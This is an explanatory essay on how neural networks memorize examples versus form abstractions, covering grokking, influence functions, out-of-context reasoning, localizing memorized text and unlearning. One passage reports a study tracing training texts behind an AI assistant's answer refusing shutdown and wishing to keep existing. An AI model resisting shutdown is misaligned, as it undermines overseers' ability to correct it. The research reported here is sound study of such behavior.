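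A model can memorize a passage without storing all of it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a list of 50 tokens takes about 830 bits. Suppose a model that knows English well, but has never seen the passage, needs only 150 bits to encode it. Another model with the same knowledge of English can then reproduce the passage by storing just those 150 bits, which record where the passage differs from the most likely wording. The other 680 bits come from what the model learned about English from other text. Experiments on the inside of models are consistent with this. *Position* reports that over half of the interventions that made a model produce memorized tokens relied only on components for general language modeling. A model may therefore need its abstractions to recite a passage word for word.

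## What shows that models also form abstractions?

The clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn arithmetic, because researchers have worked out from the weights how these networks get their answers. The evidence for large language models is less direct. It comes from estimates of which training documents shape an answer and from experiments in which models state facts that appear in none of their training documents. An exemplar learner could also produce some of these results, so each needs checking for that possibility.

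### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables. Each table gives the result of an operation for every pair of numbers. The network trains on some entries and has to work out the rest. Most of the operations used modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 8 comes after 7.

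In the best-known run, a network trained on half the entries in the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps but showed almost no sign of generalizing until step 100,000. After about a million steps, it got nearly all the unseen entries right too. The researchers called this delayed generalization "grokking".

Networks did not grok some of the tables. For x³ + xy² + y, networks trained on as much as 95% of the table memorized those entries but couldn't fill in the rest in the time allowed.

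### How the network adds

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what one such network had learned. The network was a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network in effect places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of subtracting 113. The network uses five such circles, which differ in how far each step of one turns. The turn is w = 360° × k ÷ 113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. To add a and b, the network does the following on each circle:

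1. It looks up the positions of a and b, in the form of the coordinates cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them into the position of the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It scores every possible answer c by turning back through c's angle: cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The right answer leaves a whole number of turns, which gives the highest possible score, 1.

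The network then adds up the scores from the five circles and picks the answer with the highest total. For 60 + 70, the right answer is 130 − 113 = 17. If all five circles count equally, the scores for 17 and two wrong answers are:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
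| 25 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The first circle alone can barely tell 25 from 17, which is why the network needs several.

To check that the network uses this method, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its calculation. Without the five circles, the network did no better than chance. When they kept the circles and removed everything else, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful.

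They then used the same removals to track the method through training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized and didn't use the circles. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, even for sums it had trained on, but still did poorly on new sums. Its performance on new sums improved suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as it lost its memorized answers, well after it had begun to build the general method.

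Nanda and colleagues credit much of this to weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It favors the circle method, which needs smaller weights than a memorized list does. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar technique. But the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause.

### Could stored sums explain it?

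Late generalization, or grokking, doesn't alone rule out stored examples. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in Gaussian processes, which make predictions by comparing new cases with training examples. The delay also depends on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and removed it in networks trained on arithmetic.

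The method in the weights is much harder to explain with stored examples. Suppose a learner works out 60 + 70 modulo 113, which is 17, by comparing it with stored sums that share a number with it. Every other sum with 60 in first place or 70 in second has a different answer. For example, 60 + 71 gives 18 and 59 + 70 gives 16. The closest stored sums therefore all have wrong answers. The one helpful sum would be 70 + 60, which had only a 30% chance of being in the training data.

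An exemplar learner could succeed if it treated two sums as similar when their totals lie close together on the circles, but it would have to add the numbers to compare the totals. As with Gray's transformers, the exemplar explanation works only if the similarity measure already contains the rule.

Other networks learn related methods. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the circle method in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, and confirmed the finding by changing the network's weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other operations. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led networks to add in different ways, so a method found in one network may not be present in another.

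Networks don't have to memorize before they generalize, either. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats the two as a race. It measured how long transformers of many sizes took to generalize on modular division and how long they took to memorize the same amount of random data. Small networks generalized without delay, even when they had room to memorize the whole training set. Larger ones memorized faster, so they tended to grok, meaning they memorized first and generalized later. With moduli of 197 and 199, no size of network grokked in every one of the ten runs.

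The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* suggests why a network can learn a general pattern faster than it memorizes individual examples. Every example that fits the pattern pushes the weights in a consistent direction, whereas only one example pushes them toward learning a fact specific to that example.

It is less clear whether large language models grok. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved at different points in its training. The loss on different groups of training texts settled at different times, and performance on related test questions improved only later. OLMoE sends each text through a few of its many subnetworks, and the routes for different texts became more alike even after the loss had settled.

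That fits a shift from storing separate records to using shared methods. But Li and colleagues count a text as memorized once its loss is low and stable, which is different from having a high memorization score, so the early phase may already have involved a good deal of generalization.

### Which documents shape an answer?

Researchers can't yet read the weights of a large language model in as much detail as those of the adding network. They can instead ask which training documents contributed to a particular answer. Retraining the model with each document added or removed would cost far too much, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result from the finished model:

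influence ≈ (how the answer depends on the weights) × (curvature correction) × (how the document pushes the weights)

The curvature correction accounts for the other training data, which constrain some changes to the weights more than others. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the document would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) compared four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. They were the first to apply the method to models this large. In one test, they looked for the training texts that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts only shared phrases with the answer. One was a news report about a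 government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top texts included a scene from a novel about the computer Hal and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

Arithmetic showed a similar change. For a word problem about selling clips, one of the most influential texts for the smallest model was a legal document about elevator clips, while one for the largest model was a worked calculation of the average number of friends some girls had. When the researchers translated two of the questions into Korean and Turkish, the most influential English texts lost nearly all their influence in the smallest model but kept much more of it in larger ones.

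They tested whether the method would detect memorization by trying it on six famous passages, including the opening of the Gettysburg Address. For each passage, the 100 most influential texts all contained a nearly identical copy. They found no such copying for ordinary answers, where influence was spread over many texts.

One result is evidence against models storing facts in a fully abstract form. Researchers made up a country and its first president, Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various sentences would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with his name. Rewordings helped as long as the name came last. Sentences that put the name first helped much less, even though they stated the same fact. Word order as well as meaning therefore affects what the models would learn from such a sentence.

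### Procedures and facts

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare two kinds of question. They gave models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights 40 factual questions each, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple math questions. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer and searched the top 500 for the answer itself:

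| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Math | 7.4% | 0% |

For the math questions, the most influential documents often showed a procedure instead. One task was to find the slope of the line between two points. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating slopes. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the answers to most factual questions depended on different documents. Control questions that looked like the math questions but required no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern.

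Ruis and colleagues raise an exemplar-like explanation themselves. The models might rely on rare documents that contain the exact answers, which a sample of 5 million could easily miss. They reply that the sample did contain such material. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents with the answers to individual steps, but those documents were not among the top 500. This reply is good for arithmetic but weaker for slopes and equations, where they found answers to only three steps.

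Under another exemplar reading, the model combines its records of the most similar worked problems, without needing an exact match. This would also make the same documents matter for every slope question. The influence scores can't rule this out because, like Domingos's formula, they fit both stored records and a learned rule. The models' accuracy is better evidence. The slope between (1, 2) and (3, 8) is 3, but most stored slope problems have other answers, so blending their answers would usually give the wrong number. The models got at least 80% of such questions right, so they must have applied the steps to new numbers, though they could still have taken those steps from stored examples.

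The influence scores are more reliable for the broad contrast between facts and procedures than for the rank of any one document. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in the weights doesn't always produce a matching change in what the model does. Grosse and colleagues also expected the method to miss large reorganizations during training, such as grokking. But when Ruis and colleagues removed highly influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained the model, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed documents at random.

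A more direct test is to change a model's training data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained language models on abstract, structured data before they saw any ordinary language, code or mathematics. This improved their later learning. Stored examples of the abstract data would contain none of the later subject matter, so the benefit probably came from more general skills.

### Facts that no document states

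Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can work out a fact from hints spread over many documents. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on the distances and directions between known cities and places with coded names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers from it, and no document gave its real name.

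When the researchers asked which city the code stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. It could also answer questions about the country and its food, although the extra training had covered only distances and directions.

In another task, models trained on separate inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write the function down, even one as unlikely as x + 883. In a different task, they saw single flips of biased coins. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at a 90% confidence level. For 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5, the researchers could tell from the model's probabilities which coin it had seen. Models did poorly, though better than the baseline, at identifying a mixture of two unnamed functions.

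An exemplar learner might store the distances and work out the city only when someone asks. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by putting up to 200 of the training documents directly in GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it reason in writing. The model essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins. If it couldn't infer the answer from documents in its prompt, it probably couldn't do so from memories of them. This makes the exemplar explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because the extra training used thousands of documents per city, far more than the prompt contained.

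In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence inside a newer open model, Gemma 3 12B. In many cases the extra training did little more than add one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity. Learning only that list, with the model's weights unchanged, also worked. For a hidden city or function, they added the same list wherever the code name appeared, regardless of the question.

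They suggest that the model already had a general concept, such as Tokyo or caution, and that the extra training taught it to activate that concept. For a model trained to make safe choices, the list pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages. A learner that looked up separate records for each question wouldn't need to work this way, so the exemplar reading explains this result poorly. But the result also limits what the experiments show, because the model may have formed its concept of Tokyo long before, from documents that discuss Tokyo openly, and then only connected a new name to it.

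The outcome also depended on which weights the researchers trained. When they trained all the layers, Gemma failed almost completely to name the hidden functions and cities. Training a single layer worked much better, probably because it left less room for overfitting.

Later experiments found the same kind of generalization in models' behavior. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several from 2025. Models trained on examples of insecure code could report that the code they write is insecure, and a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act as if it were from the 19th century on other subjects too. Similarity to the stored bird names would not easily explain those answers.

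An abstraction can still be wrong. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that correct and false inferences in five language models can come from the same tendency to associate ideas. Suppose a model reads about many people who live in Paris and speak French. If it then learns that someone new lives in Paris, it may correctly infer that she speaks French. If the people it read about also all happened to own parrots, it may infer just as readily that she owns one.

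## Are memorized examples and abstractions kept in separate parts of a network?

Memorized examples and abstractions are partly separate. Researchers have found weights that matter mostly for reciting memorized text. Removing them left a language model's logical reasoning almost intact but damaged its arithmetic and its recall of rare facts. The separation is clearest for material that fits no pattern, such as wrong labels and random strings. Memory of ordinary text and facts depends much more on weights that the network also uses for other things.

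Whether a network stores memorized examples separately from abstractions matters to a developer who wants to remove a memorized poem. If the poem has its own weights, the developer can set them to zero and leave the rest of the model unchanged. If those weights also handle grammar and rhyme, zeroing them will damage the model's writing in general, and zeroing only some of them may leave part of the poem in place.

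### Searching for a memorized picture

Early studies of image classifiers concluded that the last few layers memorize while earlier ones generalize. Studies of language models disagreed about where memorization happens. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) cites studies of factual knowledge that variously point to the lower, middle or final layers, and suggests that they may disagree because they define and test memorization differently.

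In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. They gave 10% of the training pictures random wrong labels to force the networks to memorize those pictures. After training, they reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained that layer on only the correctly labeled pictures. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled pictures their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels.

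For each picture, the researchers then searched for the smallest set of neurons (the network's units) that would change the network's answer when switched off. In layers that scan a picture for patterns, they counted all the units that detect the same pattern as one neuron. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabeled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones. In both cases, the neurons were scattered over many layers. Switching off the neurons for a mislabeled picture also reduced accuracy on other pictures less than switching off those for a correctly labeled one.

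The five neurons may hold only part of the memory. Suppose a picture of a frog is labeled "truck". The network's memory of that picture adds 10 points to "truck", while its general knowledge of frogs adds 8 points to "frog". Switching off neurons that supply 3 of the 10 points leaves "truck" with 7, so the answer changes to "frog" even though most of the memory remains. When the label is correct, memory and general knowledge support the same answer, so more neurons have to be switched off before the answer changes.

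### Sorting weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided up the weights another way in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The weights between two layers form a table of numbers that can be rewritten as a sum of components. Each component responds to one pattern of incoming activity and produces one outgoing pattern. The researchers ranked the components by the curvature of the loss, which is how fast its slope changes. In a trained network, the higher a component's curvature, the more a small change to it raises the loss.

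Earlier work had linked memorized examples to high curvature, because a model that has memorized an exact passage fails badly if someone disturbs the weights involved. Averaging over many texts reverses this. Suppose all of 1,000 texts rely on one component, which has a curvature of 2 for each of them. Its average is 2. Another component matters only to one memorized poem, with a curvature of 100 for the poem and 0 for everything else. Its average is 0.1. Components with low average curvature are therefore a good place to look for memorized text. The researchers estimated the average as

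curvature of a component ≈ (average squared strength of its input pattern) × (average squared effect of its output pattern on the loss)

They calculated this from about 20 million tokens of text. Then they removed low-curvature components from three of the 32 layers of the language model OLMo 2 7B, keeping 60% of the total curvature in the tables they edited. They tested the model on web passages that it had previously continued word for word, and on a range of other tasks:

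| Ability | Share of original score kept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% before, 81.2% after |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% | Trivia questions with an article: 76.0% before, 72.0% after |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% | Trivia questions without an article: 78.0% before, 64.8% after |
| Math | 66–74% | School word problems: 67.5% before, 44.7% after |
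| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% | Web passages: 99.9% before, 3.4% after |

The 16% is for famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit. BalancedSubnet, a rival method that uses a list of passages to forget to learn which weights to switch off, left 6.0% of the web passages memorized but 60.0% of the quotations. The curvature edit therefore worked much better on memorized text it had not been tuned on, but it also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

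Exact matching slightly exaggerates how much the edit reduced recitation. Given the first words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the edited model wrote "Privet Drive, London" and then returned to the original wording, which exact matching counts as a failure. When Merullo and colleagues also counted near-matches, the model produced 8.8% of the web passages and 23.8% of the quotations. It could still recite the opening of the US Constitution.

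The edited model lost the most accuracy on the rarest facts. Its accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. In math, the edit mainly damaged calculation. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on college-level math questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

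Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized its sums, because their edit sorts components by how many texts depend on them, not by whether they store examples. The circle method that Nanda and colleagues found in their adding network is an abstraction, and there is evidence that language models add with trigonometry in much the same way. But a language model would use this method only for arithmetic, so the components involved could have low average curvature and be removed along with the memorized passages. The experiment therefore supports a division between widely used and narrowly used weights, and the narrowly used ones may hold some rules as well as memorized passages.

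Curvature may not be essential to the result either. A simpler edit, which dropped the weakest components of a weight table without looking at any data, left 3.0% of the web passages and 17.5% of the quotations. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier that had trained with 10% wrong labels:

| Image classifier | Before | After curvature edit | After simpler edit |
|---|---|---|---|
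| Gives the memorized wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gives the true label for the same pictures | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Correct on new pictures | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

This is the strongest evidence for separate storage in a network trained in the ordinary way. After the network lost the memorized labels, it correctly classified two-thirds of the pictures it had learned to mislabel. The memorized labels had overridden its general knowledge without erasing it.

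The curvature edit can't target one chosen passage, because it removes narrowly used components in bulk. A follow-up paper, *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), distinguishes such "de-memorization" from unlearning. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed any memorized text, and they think it could return after further training.

Memorized examples and abstractions may also be divided between types of layer. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Merullo and colleagues edited only MLP layers. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on random strings of 0s and 1s and found that the MLP layers stored links specific to each string. The attention layers learned reusable representations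 of parts of strings, which made new strings easier to memorize. But random strings follow no rules, so the only general skill these networks could learn was how to memorize. The result may not apply to text, where memorization and abstraction develop together.

### Giving memorized examples their own neurons

If ordinary training doesn't keep memorized examples apart, a developer can try to make it do so. Maini and colleagues kept some neurons active for every picture and assigned each picture a few of the others, which stayed off for most other pictures. They called this example-tied dropout. After training, they switched off all the assigned neurons:

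| Pictures | Memorized wrong labels | Correctly labeled training pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

Most of the correctly labeled pictures that the network lost were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original collection. Under Feldman's theory, losing such cases should hurt accuracy on similar new pictures, yet overall accuracy on new pictures rose. But the network also lost thousands of wrong labels, and the benefit of losing those could hide the harm from losing rare cases.

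Wrong labels are an easy test because they conflict with everything else the network learns, whereas a memorized story uses the same words and grammar as any other story. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a language model on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In another version, they added strings of random tokens to the repeated stories so that some of the memorized text, like wrong labels, would not fit the rest of the training data. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons most responsible for the memorized text and switched those neurons off.

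The better method removed the random strings with little harm to the model. The repeated stories were harder to remove, and removing them did more damage to the model's predictions of new stories. The researchers also proved, for a simplified network, that ordinary training doesn't reach a solution that keeps memorized material separate, even when one exists.

In the first design, a strict partition, repeated stories could change only one group of neurons (the memorization neurons), and all other text could change only the rest (the general neurons). This made the model worse overall, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorization neurons still harmed the model, and the harm grew as training went on, because the general neurons had adjusted to working alongside them, even though no repeated story had changed the general neurons directly.

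The final method, also called memorization sinks, trains a shared 70% of the neurons in the MLP layers on every text. Each text also activates its own fixed subset of the other 30%. Every text reinforces grammar in the shared neurons, but the details of one story fade there as other stories change the same weights. The selected neurons are active for fewer other texts, so the details build up in them. Once the selected neurons predict the story well, little error remains to train the shared neurons on its details again.

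In the small experiment, an ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. With memorization sinks switched off, the loss was about 66% of what it would be for a model that had not memorized the stories. The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, mostly on web text. Switching off the sinks closed at least half, but not all, of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models still predicted new text about as well as ordinary ones did.

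Memorization sinks also need a label that identifies every copy of a text. The method still worked when 10% of the labels were inconsistent but did much worse at 50%. That could be a problem with real training data, which contains many near-duplicates. Ghosal and colleagues haven't yet tested whether someone determined could still extract the stories. They suggest that labeling topics instead of passages could confine a whole subject.

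### How facts are spread over neurons

A fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" is specific, but a model can state it in many ways, so it lies somewhere between a memorized passage and a general skill. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined how language models store such facts in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Earlier researchers had mostly described a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap instead described each neuron by what it adds to the model's output, and tested their descriptions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

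Researchers found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron supplies a name used in both answers and doesn't record either fact, so a developer who deleted it to remove the program's name would risk damaging the answer about the Gospel.

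This suggests that models assemble many facts from reusable parts, but it doesn't rule out parts that serve a single fact. The link between "password cracker" and "John" must be stored somewhere, perhaps in the weights that determine when the neuron activates.

The finding also bears on whether single neurons mean anything. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Many researchers had come to doubt that single neurons were meaningful after finding some that respond to unrelated things, including one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They usually explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If memories were stored this way, removing one would damage others more or less at random.

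Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, makes the broader claim that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata argued this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026, adding that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Like OLMoE, this open model uses only a few of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role, and a short description of a neuron was enough to distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

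Independent work supports part of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can describe a model's activity as sparsely with its neurons as with sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that researchers train to break activity into simpler features, largely because they thought neurons were too tangled to use.

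Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model and left out a shared expert that is always on. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire reported. The post also reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

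Another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), addressed the choice of test prompts. Researchers took up interpretability partly to predict what models will do in unexpected situations, so descriptions that hold for ordinary text may not be enough.

These objections don't show that neurons are unreadable, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's claim that about 90% of them have one main job. The 286,000 neurons also do everything involved in predicting a token, so the figure doesn't measure how many a single fact requires. But a model can have readable neurons and still spread each fact over many of them.

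Readable neurons may be more useful for checking whether a fact has been removed than for removing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to study models after unlearning. When removing a fact, whether other facts use the same neurons matters more than whether a person can describe those neurons. The "John" neuron is easy to describe, but its description suggests that other facts use it too, which is a good reason not to delete it.

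## What does each picture imply for removing dangerous knowledge?

If a network stored only examples, a developer could remove dangerous knowledge by deleting the right ones. If it stored only abstractions, deleting one example would change almost nothing, and the developer would have to remove an abstraction that harmless tasks also use. Real networks do some of both, so it matters whether the developer wants to undo the effect of particular examples or remove a whole subject.

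### Deleting one card

The nine cards of the 5-4 structure show the difference on a small scale. Suppose a learner has to forget one card and then classify it as if it were new. The card 1010 has close neighbors in its own category, A. The card 1100 belongs to B, but its two nearest neighbors, 1110 and 1101, are both in A. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the chance of a correct answer changes as follows:

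| Deleted card | Exemplar model | Prototype model (most common values) | Prototype model (averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 0.92 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.74 → 0.60 |
| 1100 | 0.70 → 0.16 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.37 |

In the exemplar model, 1010 loses its perfect match with itself, so its similarity to A falls from 1.416 to 0.416. Its similarity to B is 0.128, so the learner still classifies it correctly about three times in four. The similarity of 1100 to B, its own category, falls from 1.088 to 0.088. Its similarity to A is 0.456, so the learner now usually gets it wrong.

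A prototype made of the most common values stays the same in both cases. In each position, most of the remaining A cards still have a 1, and 0000 still fits B. (A learner that had settled on 0100 for B would switch to 0000.) The averages change because each card is a fifth or a quarter of its category. With hundreds of cards per category, the averages would barely change.

So the learner may still know the right answer after forgetting a card. It has forgotten the card in the sense that it is now exactly the learner it would have been if it had never seen that card.

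### Two standards for removal

Triantafillou and colleagues define two standards for removal, each based on a different reference model. Example removal, which they call "untraining", is judged against a reference model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set, the list of examples that a developer gives to the removal method. Knowledge removal, for which they reserve the word "unlearning", is judged against a reference model trained without any example of the concept being removed, including those missing from the forget set.

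Training involves chance, so the usual definition of example removal compares probabilities. For every possible group R of final weights, it requires that

chance that a retrained model is in R ≤ e^ε × chance that an edited model is in R + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ set how much difference is acceptable, and if both are zero the match is exact. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, if 20% of retrained models fall in some group, then between 17% and 23% of edited models must fall in it too. Triantafillou and colleagues only sketch the definition of knowledge removal. It makes the same kind of comparison with the other reference model, but they leave open how to measure closeness.

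Suppose the forget set contains 10 of the 400 robin photographs in a collection of bird photographs. A model trained on the other 390 still recognizes robins well, so the edited model should too if example removal succeeds. If knowledge removal succeeds, the edited model should do no better on robins than a model trained without any robin photographs. The two standards are the same if the forget set contains all 400.

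### Which removals change the model

Two scores help predict what example removal will do. Self-influence is another name for the memorization score. Cross-influence, which *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) defines, is the effect of training on one example on the model's answer for another:

cross-influence of i on j = chance of a correct answer for j with i in training − chance with i left out

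In the exemplar model, the card 1100 has a self-influence of 0.54. Its cross-influence is at most 0.01 on the other B cards and −0.14 on the A card 1101, because 1100 had made the model more likely to put 1101 in the wrong category.

Triantafillou and colleagues describe three outcomes:

| Self-influence | Cross-influence | Effect of example removal | Possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model doesn't change | One robin among 400 |
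| High | Low | The model fails on the forget set only | A cat mislabeled "chair" |
| High | High | The model fails on the forget set and gets worse on other examples | A lone penguin that helps the model recognize other penguins |

Near-duplicates don't fit this table well. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer records. A thousand records were unique, and the other 500 were in groups of five near-duplicates. Self-influence, measured as a reduction in loss, averaged 1.410 for unique records but only 0.495 for records with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the answers much more closely for records with near-duplicates, scoring 0.363 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, against 0.070 for unique records.

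For a record with near-duplicates, the other versions had almost as much influence as the record itself, so removing one version would do little, while removing all five could do a great deal. Adding up the scores for single examples doesn't give the effect of removing the whole group. Leaving out all 400 robins can change a lot, even though leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing.

Differential privacy is the limiting case, in which doing nothing counts as successfully removing one example. It guarantees that adding or removing any one training example changes the probability of any result by no more than the ε and δ in the formula above allow. *Unifying Re-Identification* also shows that a related guarantee limits memorization. If no single example can shift the probability of any result by more than 0.05, no memorization score can exceed 0.05.

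Such a model may still know a lot about robins, so removing that knowledge would require a large change. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the forget set grows. If δ is zero, ε is multiplied by the number of examples, so an ε of 0.1 becomes 10 for a forget set of 100. Probabilities could then differ by a factor of about 22,000.

### What a summary leaves out

If a network stores abstractions, deleting most examples changes little, but the network may lack the information needed for the deletions that do matter. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study methods that receive the trained model and the forget set but not the rest of the training data.

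One example is a learner that decides which birds count as heavy by storing a single boundary, the weight of the lightest heavy bird it saw. If one training set has heavy birds of 500, 510 and 900 grams and another has heavy birds of 500, 800 and 900 grams, the learner stores 500 in both cases. To forget the 500-gram bird, it should move the boundary to 510 in the first case and 800 in the second. It can't tell which is right from the model and the forget set, because they are the same in both cases.

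A prototype can cause the same problem. Removing 1110 and 1101 from category A should change its prototype from 1111 to 1011, but a learner that has only the prototype and those two cards can't work that out. An average is easier to update, because a learner that also knows how many cards went into it can find the average of the rest by subtraction. An exemplar learner can handle any request because it still has all the other records.

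Radić and colleagues prove that if a boundary learner has to support the later removal of up to m examples, it must keep on the order of m times as much information about its training data as ordinary learning keeps. The proof concerns learners that must handle every possible training set and deletion request, so a method could still work well on typical ones. A developer who has kept the training data can also avoid the problem by consulting it.

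### A forget set is only a sample

A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge rarely has every relevant example. In the 5-4 structure, suppose the developer deletes four of the five A cards and misses 0111. The exemplar model's chance of putting the new card 1111 in A falls only from 0.90 to 0.69. The prototype model's chance stays above 0.99 because its new A prototype, 0111, is still far closer to 1111 than the B prototype is.

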